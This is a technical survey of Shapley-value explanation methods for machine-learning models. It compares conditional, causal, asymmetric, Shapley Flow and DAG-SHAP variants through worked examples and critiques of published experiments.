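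Choosing a method by application is sound but incomplete advice, because a single application can raise several questions. In lending, a programmer may ask which inputs the code uses, which marginal values answer. A regulator may ask whether the decisions carry information about sex, which conditional values address. A rejected applicant may ask what would happen after a pay rise. Neither method answers this in general, because the answer depends on what else the pay rise would change. The geneticist has a similar problem, since a gene can predict a response without causing it. Sarpong and Commey endorse the rule that every paper should name the variant it computes, which tells readers what question the paper answered but not whether it was the relevant one.

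### Estimating the conditional distribution

Counting past readings gives the conditional distribution for the two-reading controller. Most datasets are harder because every coalition has its own distribution to model and a continuous measurement may never repeat exactly.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how inferring missing features can fail when every feature of the case being explained has a value that occurs nowhere else in the data. Any coalition with at least one known feature then matches only that case, so $v(S)=f(x)$ and all the features receive equal credit, whatever the model does. A common alternative is to train a second model to predict the first one's output from the known features. Yeh and colleagues prove that this gives the same useless result if the second model perfectly minimises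 its error on the training data. Restricting the second model's flexibility can prevent this, but the restriction then influences the explanation.

Drawing missing values from similar cases instead of exact matches works better with few features than with many. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that when there are many features, few cases are similar in every respect, and accepting less similar ones breaks the links between features again. They recommend fitting a standard family of distributions when its form nearly matches the data. Otherwise they suggest a generative model, which learns to produce realistic missing values, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

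Estimation has since become faster. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can predict on a new table without further training. On data about abalone, a shellfish, TabPFN beat the previous best method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although on different hardware. It was slightly worse than tree-based methods at explaining models whose outputs change in jumps. Nobody knows the true Shapley values for real data, so these scores measure how closely the estimated coalition values match the model's full predictions. In simulations, this measure tracks the actual error well.

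Strongly coupled features remain difficult to handle. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, Gnasso's 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not help. Assuming the wrong kind of dependence also biased the estimates for the pair. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a group of nearly interchangeable features, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

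### Giving credit to groups

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, make grouping automatic. Their method tests whether two sets of features, $G$ and $H$, contribute separately. If they do, the value of knowing both is the sum of what each adds alone. The method merges them when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$|v(G\cup H)-v(G)-v(H)+v(\varnothing)|>\varepsilon$$

The algorithm tests one feature against all the rest and, if it finds an interaction, repeatedly halves the rest to find which features are involved. Its running time grows roughly as $n\log n$, and the user doesn't need to supply a causal graph. The algorithm credits each final group with the amount that group adds to the average output on its own.

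For the two readings, conditional sampling gives $|1-1-1+\tfrac12|=\tfrac12$, so any threshold below $\tfrac12$ puts them in one group with a joint attribution of $\tfrac12$. Grouping them avoids giving the unused reading its own credit and makes attributions less sensitive to redundant columns. When Sivill and Flach added an unused copy of one feature to a synthetic dataset and retrained their model, the average error of conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150, while that of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074.

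Grouping can also discard the detail an explanation was meant to provide. In the loan example, A and B interact inside the model, so the method puts A, B and C together and gives the group all 3/4. Sivill and Flach acknowledge this problem for models that do not split into separate sums. They also found that the groups varied widely with $\varepsilon$ under conditional sampling. Their experiments assumed that the features followed a joint normal distribution. Even when the grouping is right, as it is for the two readings, an engineer who needs to know which wire to repair must look beyond the operating data.

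## Using a causal graph to fill in missing features

To answer the rejected applicant's question about a pay rise, a method needs to know which other inputs would respond to the pay. Causal Shapley values take that information from a causal graph of the features, which the user must supply. To find the value of a coalition, the method sets the known features by intervention, lets their effects respond, and averages the model's output:

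$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is known. Marginal sampling draws age and seniority from all employees. Conditional sampling draws both from employees with the same education, even though education doesn't affect age. The causal method draws age from all employees and lets only seniority depend on education.

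If the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes, the calculation is a series of draws. The software goes through the missing features from causes to effects and draws each one given its direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}_j$:

$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P(X_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

Any direct cause in $S$ keeps its known value. The only difference from conditional sampling is that a known effect does not affect how its causes are sampled.

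### Direct and indirect effects

When a feature joins a coalition, its value goes into the model, and it may also change features that are still missing. Heskes and colleagues separate the two. Let $w$ be the average output when feature $i$ takes its known value but the other missing features keep the distribution they had before $i$ joined. Then

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\underbrace{w-v(S)}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})-w}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

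Marginal Shapley values capture only direct effects, because marginal sampling draws the missing features without regard to the values of the known ones. A genetic marker that affects a disease through a protein therefore gets a value of zero if the model's output depends only on the protein.

Suppose the graph for the two-reading controller, which outputs the current reading and ignores the previous one, has an arrow from the previous reading to the current one. If the previous reading is added first, its direct effect is 0 because the controller doesn't use it. Its indirect effect is 1/2, because setting it to its observed value also makes the current reading 1, which raises the average output from 1/2 to 1. If the previous reading is added second, it changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives the previous reading a Shapley value of 1/4, all of it indirect. The current reading also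 gets 1/4, all of it direct.

Conditional values also give each reading 1/4, whichever reading the policy uses, but causal values with this graph depend on the policy. If the policy outputs the previous reading, the current reading gets 0 and the previous reading gets 1/2. If it outputs the average of the two, the current reading gets 1/8 and the previous reading gets 3/8.

### Three graphs for the same data

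The result depends on the arrow running from the previous reading to the current one. If it ran the other way, or if a common cause produced both readings, setting the previous reading would leave the current one equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Causal graph | $v(x_2)$ | Current reading | Previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous causes current | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Current causes previous | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
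| A common cause produces both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three graphs are compatible with the same operating record, in which the two readings are always equal, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) gives the general rule that, even without hidden common causes or cycles, the pattern of independence in the data usually narrows the possibilities only to a class of graphs. The graphs in a class link the same pairs of variables, and they agree on the direction of any two arrows that meet at one variable and come from variables that are not linked to each other. Two linked variables alone have no such meeting point, so the arrow between them can go either way.

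Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the choice of graph. Here the current reading came after the previous one, so it cannot have caused it, which rules out one graph. The choice between the other two depends on what "the previous reading" means. If it means the pressure in the plant a minute ago, that pressure caused the present one, and each reading gets 1/4. If it means the number the sensor recorded, the plant's state produced both numbers. Changing the old record would not have changed the new one, so the previous reading gets 0. Even complete knowledge of the plant would not settle which of these to explain, so an engineer would still have to decide.

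Even with the right graph, the data may not determine the effect of an intervention if there are hidden common causes. Checking this for every coalition would be slow, but Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that it is enough to check the interventions on single features. Do-Shapley values explain the real outcome, such as the salary an employee is paid, instead of the model's prediction. The paper treats "causal Shapley values" as another name for do-Shapley values, but the two can differ greatly when the outcome causes the features.

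### When only a rough order is known

Few users can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects, and to state why the features within each group are correlated. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if they influence one another, but not if a hidden common cause explains the correlation. The result is a causal chain graph, with arrows between groups and undirected links inside them.

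Marginal and conditional values are both special cases of this approach. When all the features are in one group, attributing their dependence to a common cause gives marginal values, and attributing it to mutual influence gives conditional ones. This supports Rozenfeld's complaint that conditional values treat correlated features as causes of each other. It also means that interpreting marginal values as claims about the world requires assuming that no feature affects any other.

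Heskes and colleagues tried the method on data about bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict daily rentals from seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011, the cosine and sine of the time of year, and four weather measurements. They put the day count first in the causal order, then the season, then the weather. They attributed the link between the two season variables to a common cause and the links among the weather variables to mutual influence.

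For example, on 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, in nearly the same way, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values credited both season and temperature, and explained the two days differently. Over the whole test set, they gave season much more of the credit for busy summers and quiet winters than marginal values did.

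This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, since nobody knows the correct split between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues defend their split by citing psychological work on how people explain events, and they call for user studies. The choice of method mattered much less in their other dataset, on Alzheimer's disease, where the features were only weakly related and the marginal and causal values were very similar.

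### Impossible inputs remain

Filling in missing features with a causal graph can still give the model unrealistic inputs, because setting an effect leaves its causes free to take values that would never have produced it. For example, suppose again that the previous reading causes the current one, and the controller is $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$. Setting the previous reading to 1 brings the current one to 1, so $v(x_2)=1$. Setting the current reading to 1 does not affect the previous one, so $v(x_1)$ is still 6, as under marginal sampling. The attributions are 2.75 for the current reading and −2.25 for the previous one, about half the size of the marginal values.

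*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a worse case, where a person's credit affects whether they fail a check. When the method fixes the result of the check and draws credit without regard to that result, two coalitions have no defined value for one of the two people in the example. The formula for every feature uses those coalitions, so none of that person's causal Shapley values is defined.

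The bike model has the same problem. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's guide to the software package shapr, lists the order in which shapr draws the missing features when only the cosine of the date is known. It draws the day count, then the sine given the day count, then the weather given the day count, sine and cosine. Because shapr ignores the known cosine when it draws the sine, the model can receive a sine and cosine that together match no day of the year.

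### When the outcome causes the features

A disease produces its symptoms, so in diagnosis the thing to be predicted is often a cause of the inputs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can make an attribution misleading. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Let $C$ be the carbohydrates eaten, $Y$ be 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ be random noise:

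$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat for breakfast. Once glucose is known, however, the probability of diabetes depends on breakfast. If the reading is 133 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, that probability is about 96% when $C$ is 40, 47% when it is 60 and 3% when it is 80, because a larger breakfast accounts for more of the high glucose.

Glucose is a collider, a variable with arrows pointing to it from two others. Learning a collider's value makes its causes informative about each other, even if they are independent. This association is called collider bias. Breakfast contributes zero when it is added first, but a large breakfast contributes a negative amount when glucose is already known. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast averages these two contributions. In a chart of these values, eating carbohydrates seems to protect against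 diabetes.

The causal methods described so far do not fix this. In a causal Shapley calculation for the diagnostic model, a large breakfast still gets a negative value, because it lowers the predicted risk once someone has set the glucose. Do-Shapley values, which explain the disease itself, give zero to both features, since changing a patient's breakfast or glucose reading does not change whether the patient has diabetes in this example. These zeros are correct about causes, but they do not help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative.

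Martin and Haufe's solution, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the rest. It observes that feature and sets the others by intervention. The contribution of $X_j$ to a coalition $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. Setting the glucose by intervention cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast reveals nothing about the disease and gets zero. Breakfast still affects the attribution of glucose, because a high reading is stronger evidence of diabetes in a patient who ate little.

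The corrected contribution treats $X_j$ and $S$ differently, so it cannot be derived from a single characteristic function $v$. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the values need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so they are not Shapley values in the strict sense.

The original attribution was also correct about the predictor. A good diagnostic program should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, and a developer who saw an attribution of zero for breakfast might conclude that the program did not use it. The negative value misleads only someone who reads it as a fact about diet and disease.

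Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature was mainly a collider, observing it changed the apparent importance of the first, but setting it by intervention did not. They estimated the graphs from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear with non-normal noise. Under these assumptions, the data can reveal the direction of arrows that independence relations alone cannot determine.

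Martin and Haufe also predicted the level of the protein PKA from seven other proteins measured in cells, using a causal graph known from earlier research. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. PKC's conventional Shapley values were mixed or even negative, and cc-Shapley restored the slight positive association. Collider bias is a plausible explanation because the graph contains colliders between the two proteins. But the calculation used samples from a causal model fitted to the measurements, and no independent measure of PKC's importance was available. Agreement with the one-feature association is weak evidence, since they also show that such associations can miss features that matter only in combination.

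### Learning the graph and reweighting the values

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to infer the graph from data so that the user doesn't have to supply it. Their method starts with the PC algorithm, which links every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given certain other variables. It orients as many of the remaining links as the data allow. Another algorithm then uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. The method multiplies the strengths along each path from feature $i$ to the outcome and sums these products to get the feature's total effect $W_i$.

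The method computes causal Shapley values $\phi_i$ from the learned graph, multiplies each by a weight $\gamma_i$, and rescales the results so that they add up correctly:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|},\qquad \phi_i^{\text{new}}=\gamma_i\phi_i\cdot\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j\gamma_j\phi_j}$$

The result cannot satisfy all four Shapley axioms, because only the original Shapley values do. Ng and colleagues nevertheless present it as preserving the properties of SHAP that imply those axioms. Rescaling restores efficiency, and a null player still gets zero. But symmetry fails because two features with identical contributions can have different weights, and linearity fails because the last factor depends on the model.

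The last factor can reverse the signs of the attributions. Suppose a model adds up two unrelated features, which contribute +3 and −2 to a prediction that is 1 above average. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted values are 0.9 and −1.4, which add up to −0.5. To make the total 1, the method multiplies both by −2 and reports −1.8 and +2.8, so each feature appears to have pushed the output in the opposite direction from its real effect. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted values cancel and the method divides by zero.

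The example also breaks consistency, the property that a feature's attribution should not fall when its contributions rise. Raising the first feature's contribution from 0 to 3 lowers its final value from 0 to −1.8. Ng and colleagues prove consistency only for the values before rescaling, but state that it also holds afterward.

The weights also describe the real-world outcome, while the Shapley values describe the model. In one simulation by Ng and colleagues, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and both lead people to drink coffee, which is harmless. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero, which they count as a success. But SHAP with independent sampling, which gives zero to any feature the model does not use, gave coffee 1.82. The model was evidently using coffee as a stand-in for smoking and stress, and the zero from Causal SHAP hid this.

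Causal SHAP was tested on two medical datasets by adding features to a model's input in order of importance and measuring how well the model then separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.8594 on irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 on colorectal cancer, while the best competing method scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. Results varied by about 0.02 from run to run, so these differences are not evidence that Causal SHAP is better.

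### When the graph is wrong

A missing arrow is especially harmful in Causal SHAP. If the PC algorithm wrongly deletes a feature's only path to the outcome, the feature gets a weight of zero, and rescaling moves its credit to other features. This error is more likely when features are strongly coupled. In the two-reading controller, once one reading is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of the output, so the algorithm can delete the link from the current reading, even though it is the only one the program uses. The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Ng and colleagues leave hidden common causes and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

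The evidence on how causal Shapley values perform when the graph is wrong is indirect. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated data with known causal effects. For features with no causes of their own, causal Shapley values almost exactly reproduced the ranking by true effect, and conditional values did considerably worse. However, the causal methods were given the equations that generated the data, so the comparison shows how well they can perform when the graph is right.

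Michiels and colleagues then introduced errors into the graph for their own method, which uses the model's gradients instead of coalitions. Removing or reversing arrows made the method less accurate, while adding false ones did almost no harm. A false arrow between unrelated features is harmless because its strength, estimated from the data, is near zero, but one between correlated features can do harm. In the controller, an arrow from the previous reading to the current one would have full strength and move half the credit, whether or not it was real.

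Users who cannot settle on one graph could compute attributions under each plausible graph and report the range. For the previous reading, that range is 0 to 1/4. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, which concerns advice to people whom a model has rejected, likewise keeps every graph in the class that fits the data.

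## Crediting causes before effects, and links instead of features

If the previous reading causes the current one, causal Shapley values still split the credit equally between them, because in half of the orders the effect joins before its cause. Asymmetric Shapley values leave those orders out. They use the same marginal contributions as ordinary Shapley values, but the user chooses how much weight $w(\pi)$ each order $\pi$ receives:

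$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $B_i^\pi$ is the set of features that join before $i$, and the weights add up to 1. *Asymmetric Shapley values* describes two ways to choose the weights. The "distal" approach allows only orders in which known causes precede their effects. The "proximate" approach reverses those orders and favours immediate causes. Neither needs a complete causal graph, so a user who knows only that age comes before education can impose that one constraint and weight the remaining orders equally.

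Suppose the two-reading controller's previous reading must be added first, and the missing reading is inferred from the known one. The previous reading then gets all the credit, $v(x_2)-v(\varnothing)=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, even though the controller ignores it, and the current reading gets $1-1=0$.

This result violates the symmetry axiom, which requires equal shares here because either reading alone raises $v$ to 1 under conditional sampling. *Asymmetric Shapley values* rejects the axiom for cases like this because, if one feature fully determines another, a user may want to credit only the first. The other three axioms still hold, because they hold in each order and therefore in any weighted average of orders. But they don't determine a unique answer, because different weights can give different answers.

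### When the root cause is the right answer

In an experiment on census data, researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They applied the distal approach by requiring age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the network's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric value credits it for its effect through those features. This is useful to someone asking how much a person's sex affects the prediction, directly or through other features.

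Reversing the order, so that effects are credited before causes, gives a narrower test for discrimination. In one simulation of university admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were non-zero in both simulations. When department was always added before gender, the value for gender was zero in the first simulation but not in the second. The test assumes that choice of department is a fair route from gender to admission, which someone has to decide on other grounds.

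Crediting the root cause misleads the engineer with a broken wire. If the previous reading comes first in the order, it gets an attribution of 1/2 and the current reading gets 0, whether the controller outputs the current reading, the previous reading or their average. If the current reading comes first, it gets all the credit for all three controllers. This matches the code of the controller that outputs the current reading, but only because of the chosen order.

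Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric values may suit chains of events with a clear order in time, because people tend to blame the root cause in such chains. They also show that the values are fragile. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 for an output of 1. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes nothing in the data, but the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2. The example also contradicts the common summary, repeated by Parafita and colleagues, that asymmetric values give more credit to ancestors. The supposed cause gets no credit here because neither feature is informative until the other is known.

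### Order and sampling are separate choices

Any feature order can be combined with any way of filling in the missing features, and the attributions depend on both. When the controller's previous reading comes first, conditional sampling gives that reading 1/2 and marginal sampling gives it 0. Causal sampling gives the previous reading 1/2 if it causes the current reading and 0 if a common cause produces both. Bucur (2025), who co-wrote the causal Shapley paper, recommends causal sampling when the goal is to explain the process that generated the data.

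Conditional and causal sampling agree if the causal graph is complete, has no hidden common causes, and every feature joins the coalition after its causes. A coalition then never contains an effect without its causes, so conditional sampling never has to infer a missing cause from a known effect. For features sorted into groups, Olsen gives the corresponding condition that mutual influence explains all the links inside each group.

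Restricting the order also avoids some impossible inputs. The controller $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ had causal Shapley values of 2.75 and −2.25. With the previous reading first, they become 0 for the current reading and 1/2 for the previous one, because the calculation never uses the coalition containing only the current reading. The restriction reduces computation too, leaving only 20 of the 128 coalitions in the bike-rental model under the causal order that Heskes and colleagues chose. For more complicated graphs, *Más allá de Shapley* (2026) provides an exact algorithm for single-root trees and a method for sampling valid orders from any graph without cycles.

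### Following credit along the arrows

A single number per feature cannot show both that the controller reads the current value and that the previous value produced it. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) therefore assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph, including those that run from the features into the model.

Their algorithm compares the input being explained with a background input. It starts with every feature at its background value and then changes a root cause to its actual value. It sends this change along one outgoing arrow, recalculates the feature at the other end, and continues until the change reaches the model's output. It tries the next arrow only after that. Each time the output changes, the algorithm credits every arrow on the route with the full change in output. It averages these credits over all orders in which it could try the arrows, and over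 background inputs if there are several.

Suppose the previous reading causes the current one and both are 1. With a background of (1,1), nothing changes. With a background of (0,0), changing the previous reading to 1 changes the current reading to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over the two backgrounds gives 1/2 to the arrow between the readings, 1/2 to the arrow from the current reading to the output, and 0 to the arrow from the previous reading to the output. These credits show an engineer where the change started and how it reached the output.

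The credits on the arrows crossing any cut between the root causes and the output add up to the total change. A cut just before the output recovers the marginal values in this example, and a cut just after the root recovers the asymmetric ones. Adding up the credits on the outgoing arrows of both readings gives 1 instead of 1/2, because the same change passes through both readings.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a survival model trained on health data from 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a background person aged 35, age had a marginal value of 0.10 and an asymmetric value of 0.16, both raising the predicted risk. Its conditional value was −0.26. This value was negative because the 40-year-old's magnesium level suggested someone older, so learning the true age lowered the prediction.

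The same case shows that asymmetric values depend on how the graph is drawn. Measured serum protein got a marginal value of −0.09 but an asymmetric value of 0, because the credit went to "blood protein", a grouping that the researchers had added to the graph. Shapley Flow shows both values. It also had no error on linear models, for either direct or indirect effects. Its advantage there over methods that give one number per feature is nearly true by definition, since one number cannot match two different targets.

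Shapley Flow needs a complete graph and a model of how each feature responds to its causes. It can also run the model being explained on impossible inputs. For $g$, it assigns 5.5 and −5 to the arrows into the output, exactly matching the marginal values. *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduces a related method, the recursive Shapley value, which traces how changes at the root causes spread through a graph. *PWSHAP* (2023) uses an assumed graph for a narrower task, splitting up the effect of one binary variable, such as a medical treatment.

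### DAG-SHAP

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats arrows as players, but sums their credit into one value per feature. Its method, DAG-SHAP, is named after the directed acyclic graph, a causal graph without cycles. When an arrow joins a coalition, it carries the actual value of the feature it starts from, while that feature's other outgoing arrows may still carry random values. An arrow out of a feature can join only after all the arrows into that feature have joined.

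In Sun and colleagues' main example, $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus random noise, the model takes both features as inputs, and the input to explain is (0.2, 0.8). They do not specify the model. Suppose it multiplies the two features, and that $X_1$ and the noise are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average output is then 7/12, or about 0.583, and the output to explain is 0.16.

Three orders are valid. In the first order, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ joins first. $X_2$ then averages 0.7 while the model still receives a random $X_1$ averaging 0.5, so the average output falls to 0.35. Sending 0.2 from $X_1$ to the model lowers the average output to 0.14, and sending 0.8 from $X_2$ raises it to 0.16. The table gives each arrow's contribution in all three orders.

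| Order in which the arrows join | $X_1\to X_2$ | $X_1\to$ output | $X_2\to$ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1\to X_2$, $X_1\to$ output, $X_2\to$ output | −0.233 | −0.210 | 0.020 |
| $X_1\to X_2$, $X_2\to$ output, $X_1\to$ output | −0.233 | −0.240 | 0.050 |
| $X_1\to$ output, $X_1\to X_2$, $X_2\to$ output | −0.060 | −0.383 | 0.020 |
| Average | −0.176 | −0.278 | 0.030 |

Adding up the values on each feature's outgoing arrows gives −0.453 for $X_1$ and 0.030 for $X_2$. The value for $X_2$ is positive because DAG-SHAP credits $X_2$ only with what it adds beyond its cause, $X_1$. An $X_2$ of 0.8 is below its overall average of 1 but above the 0.7 expected given $X_1$.

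Sun and colleagues judge attribution methods by four criteria:

- **Causality.** A feature's value reflects its effect on the output under "appropriate interventions", and not mere correlation.
- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the gap between the output and the average output.
- **Externality.** The calculation includes coalitions that contain the feature's descendants, so that the feature shares in what they achieve together.
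- **Exogeneity.** A feature gets credit only for its own influence, and not for what it inherits from other features.

According to their comparison, only DAG-SHAP meets all four. The next table applies the other methods to the multiplication example and lists the objection to each.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Criterion it fails | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.312 | −0.112 | Causality | Setting $X_1$ does not affect $X_2$ |
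| Conditional | −0.302 | −0.122 | Causality | Learning $X_2$ changes the estimate of its cause |
| Causal | −0.342 | −0.082 | Causality | It sets $X_2$ to 0.8 without the $X_1$ that helped produce it |
| Asymmetric | −0.443 | 0.020 | Externality | $X_1$ never joins after $X_2$ |
| DAG-SHAP | −0.453 | 0.030 | None | |

They fault Shapley Flow on efficiency, because its feature totals count some changes twice, and on exogeneity, because it supposedly lets only root causes contribute anything of their own. They fault the recursive Shapley value on efficiency, exogeneity, and externality.

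### Are the criteria neutral?

The causality criterion depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". Marginal Shapley values measure the effects of intervening on the program's inputs, while causal Shapley values measure the effects of intervening on the features themselves. Sun and colleagues call it incoherent to set $X_2$ to 0.8 without setting $X_1$ to 0.2. But DAG-SHAP itself gives one feature two values at once, which is at least as artificial, because it sends 0.2 from $X_1$ to $X_2$ while sending the model a different value of $X_1$.

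Sun and colleagues apply the exogeneity criterion unevenly. They say that causal Shapley values mix a feature's own contribution with what it inherits, yet they count these values as satisfying the criterion. They also count conditional values as satisfying it, although those depend on correlations by design. The criticism of Shapley Flow is mistaken for the version that Wang and colleagues ran, which attaches a separate noise source to every feature. In that version, the noise in $X_2$ would be a root cause and would receive its own credit.

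The four criteria also do not uniquely determine DAG-SHAP, whereas Shapley's axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value. Giving the three orders unequal positive weights would change the attributions and still satisfy all four criteria. DAG-SHAP is also fragile in the same way as asymmetric values, though less so. In the example where the model outputs 1 if exactly one feature is 1, the zero-strength arrow changes the DAG-SHAP values from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3.

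One worked example meant to show DAG-SHAP's advantage depends on an inconsistency. The output is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is again $X_1$ plus noise between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 2). Sun and colleagues report 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$, and say that $X_1$ deserves more credit because it also acts through $X_2$. But they set both features to 0 in the empty coalition and draw the noise at random in the others. If the noise is 0 whenever it is missing, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1. If $X_1$ and the noise are both random whenever they are missing, it gives each 1/2. The tie is reasonable in both cases because $X_1$ and the noise each contribute 1 to the output of 2.

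The criteria describe a coherent aim, which is to separate what a feature adds from what it inherits while giving causes a share of the credit for joint effects. Someone with that aim has good reason to use DAG-SHAP. But failing these criteria is not a defect in a method used to find out which inputs a program reads, or what would happen after setting $X_2$ alone.

### What the DAG-SHAP experiments measured

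The software estimates the values by drawing a random valid order of the arrows and adding them one at a time. After each addition, it simulates the features from causes to effects, runs the model, and credits the new arrow with the change in output. The published pseudocode finds valid orders by shuffling all the arrows and discarding invalid orders. This works for three arrows, where half of the orders are valid. In the largest test, with 100 features and 200 arrows, only about one order in $10^{24}$ is valid, so a practical program must construct valid orders directly. Sun and colleagues report 57.5 seconds for 128 orders on 128 processor threads.

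The researchers compared DAG-SHAP with four other methods on simulated data, the census data and a dataset on young men's wages. The table gives the average absolute error against their benchmark when the model was a neural network.

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
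| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came first on all three datasets with a model made of decision trees, but the benchmark almost guarantees this result. To build it, Sun and colleagues split each feature that had several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. Because each copy has only one outgoing arrow, ordering the copies is the same as ordering the arrows, so the benchmark is equivalent to DAG-SHAP. DAG-SHAP's remaining error comes from sampling and from estimating how features respond to their causes. The experiments confirm that the software computes what the definition prescribes, but not that the definition gives better explanations. They also omit the closest competitors, Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value.

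### The two-reading controller under each variant

DAG-SHAP gives the controller's previous reading 1/2 and its current reading 0, as asymmetric values do. The arrow from the previous reading to the current one receives the whole 1/2, because once the previous reading has fixed the current one, sending the current reading to the model adds nothing. If the controller output the previous reading instead, each reading's total would be the same, but the credit would go to the arrow from the previous reading to the output. Adding up the arrows' credit for each reading therefore loses the information that distinguishes the two controllers.

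The table compares the variants when both readings are 1. Each pair gives the current reading's value, then the previous reading's.

| Variant | Controller outputs the current reading | Controller outputs the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| ManifoldShap, only the pairs that occur | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Shapley Sets with conditional sampling | 1/2 jointly | 1/2 jointly |
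| Causal, previous causes current | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| Causal, common cause | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Asymmetric conditional, previous first | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Asymmetric conditional, current first | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Asymmetric causal, previous causes current | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Shapley Flow, outgoing arrows added up | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |

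## When the features are moments in time

The two-reading controller's input is already a very short time series, with the same quantity measured at two moments. Most forecasting and monitoring models read a longer window, with several variables measured at every step. If each measurement is a player, a detector that reads 69 signals for ten steps has 690 players, and a classifier that reads a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) for 1,000 steps has 12,000.

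KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, handles many players by sampling coalitions. It runs the model on each sampled coalition and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this linear model approximate the Shapley values. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) report in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* that even this procedure fails on long windows, because the weights become too small for a computer to represent. With 12,000 players, a coalition containing half of them has a weight below $10^{-3600}$, whereas the smallest positive standard floating-point number is near $10^{-323}$.

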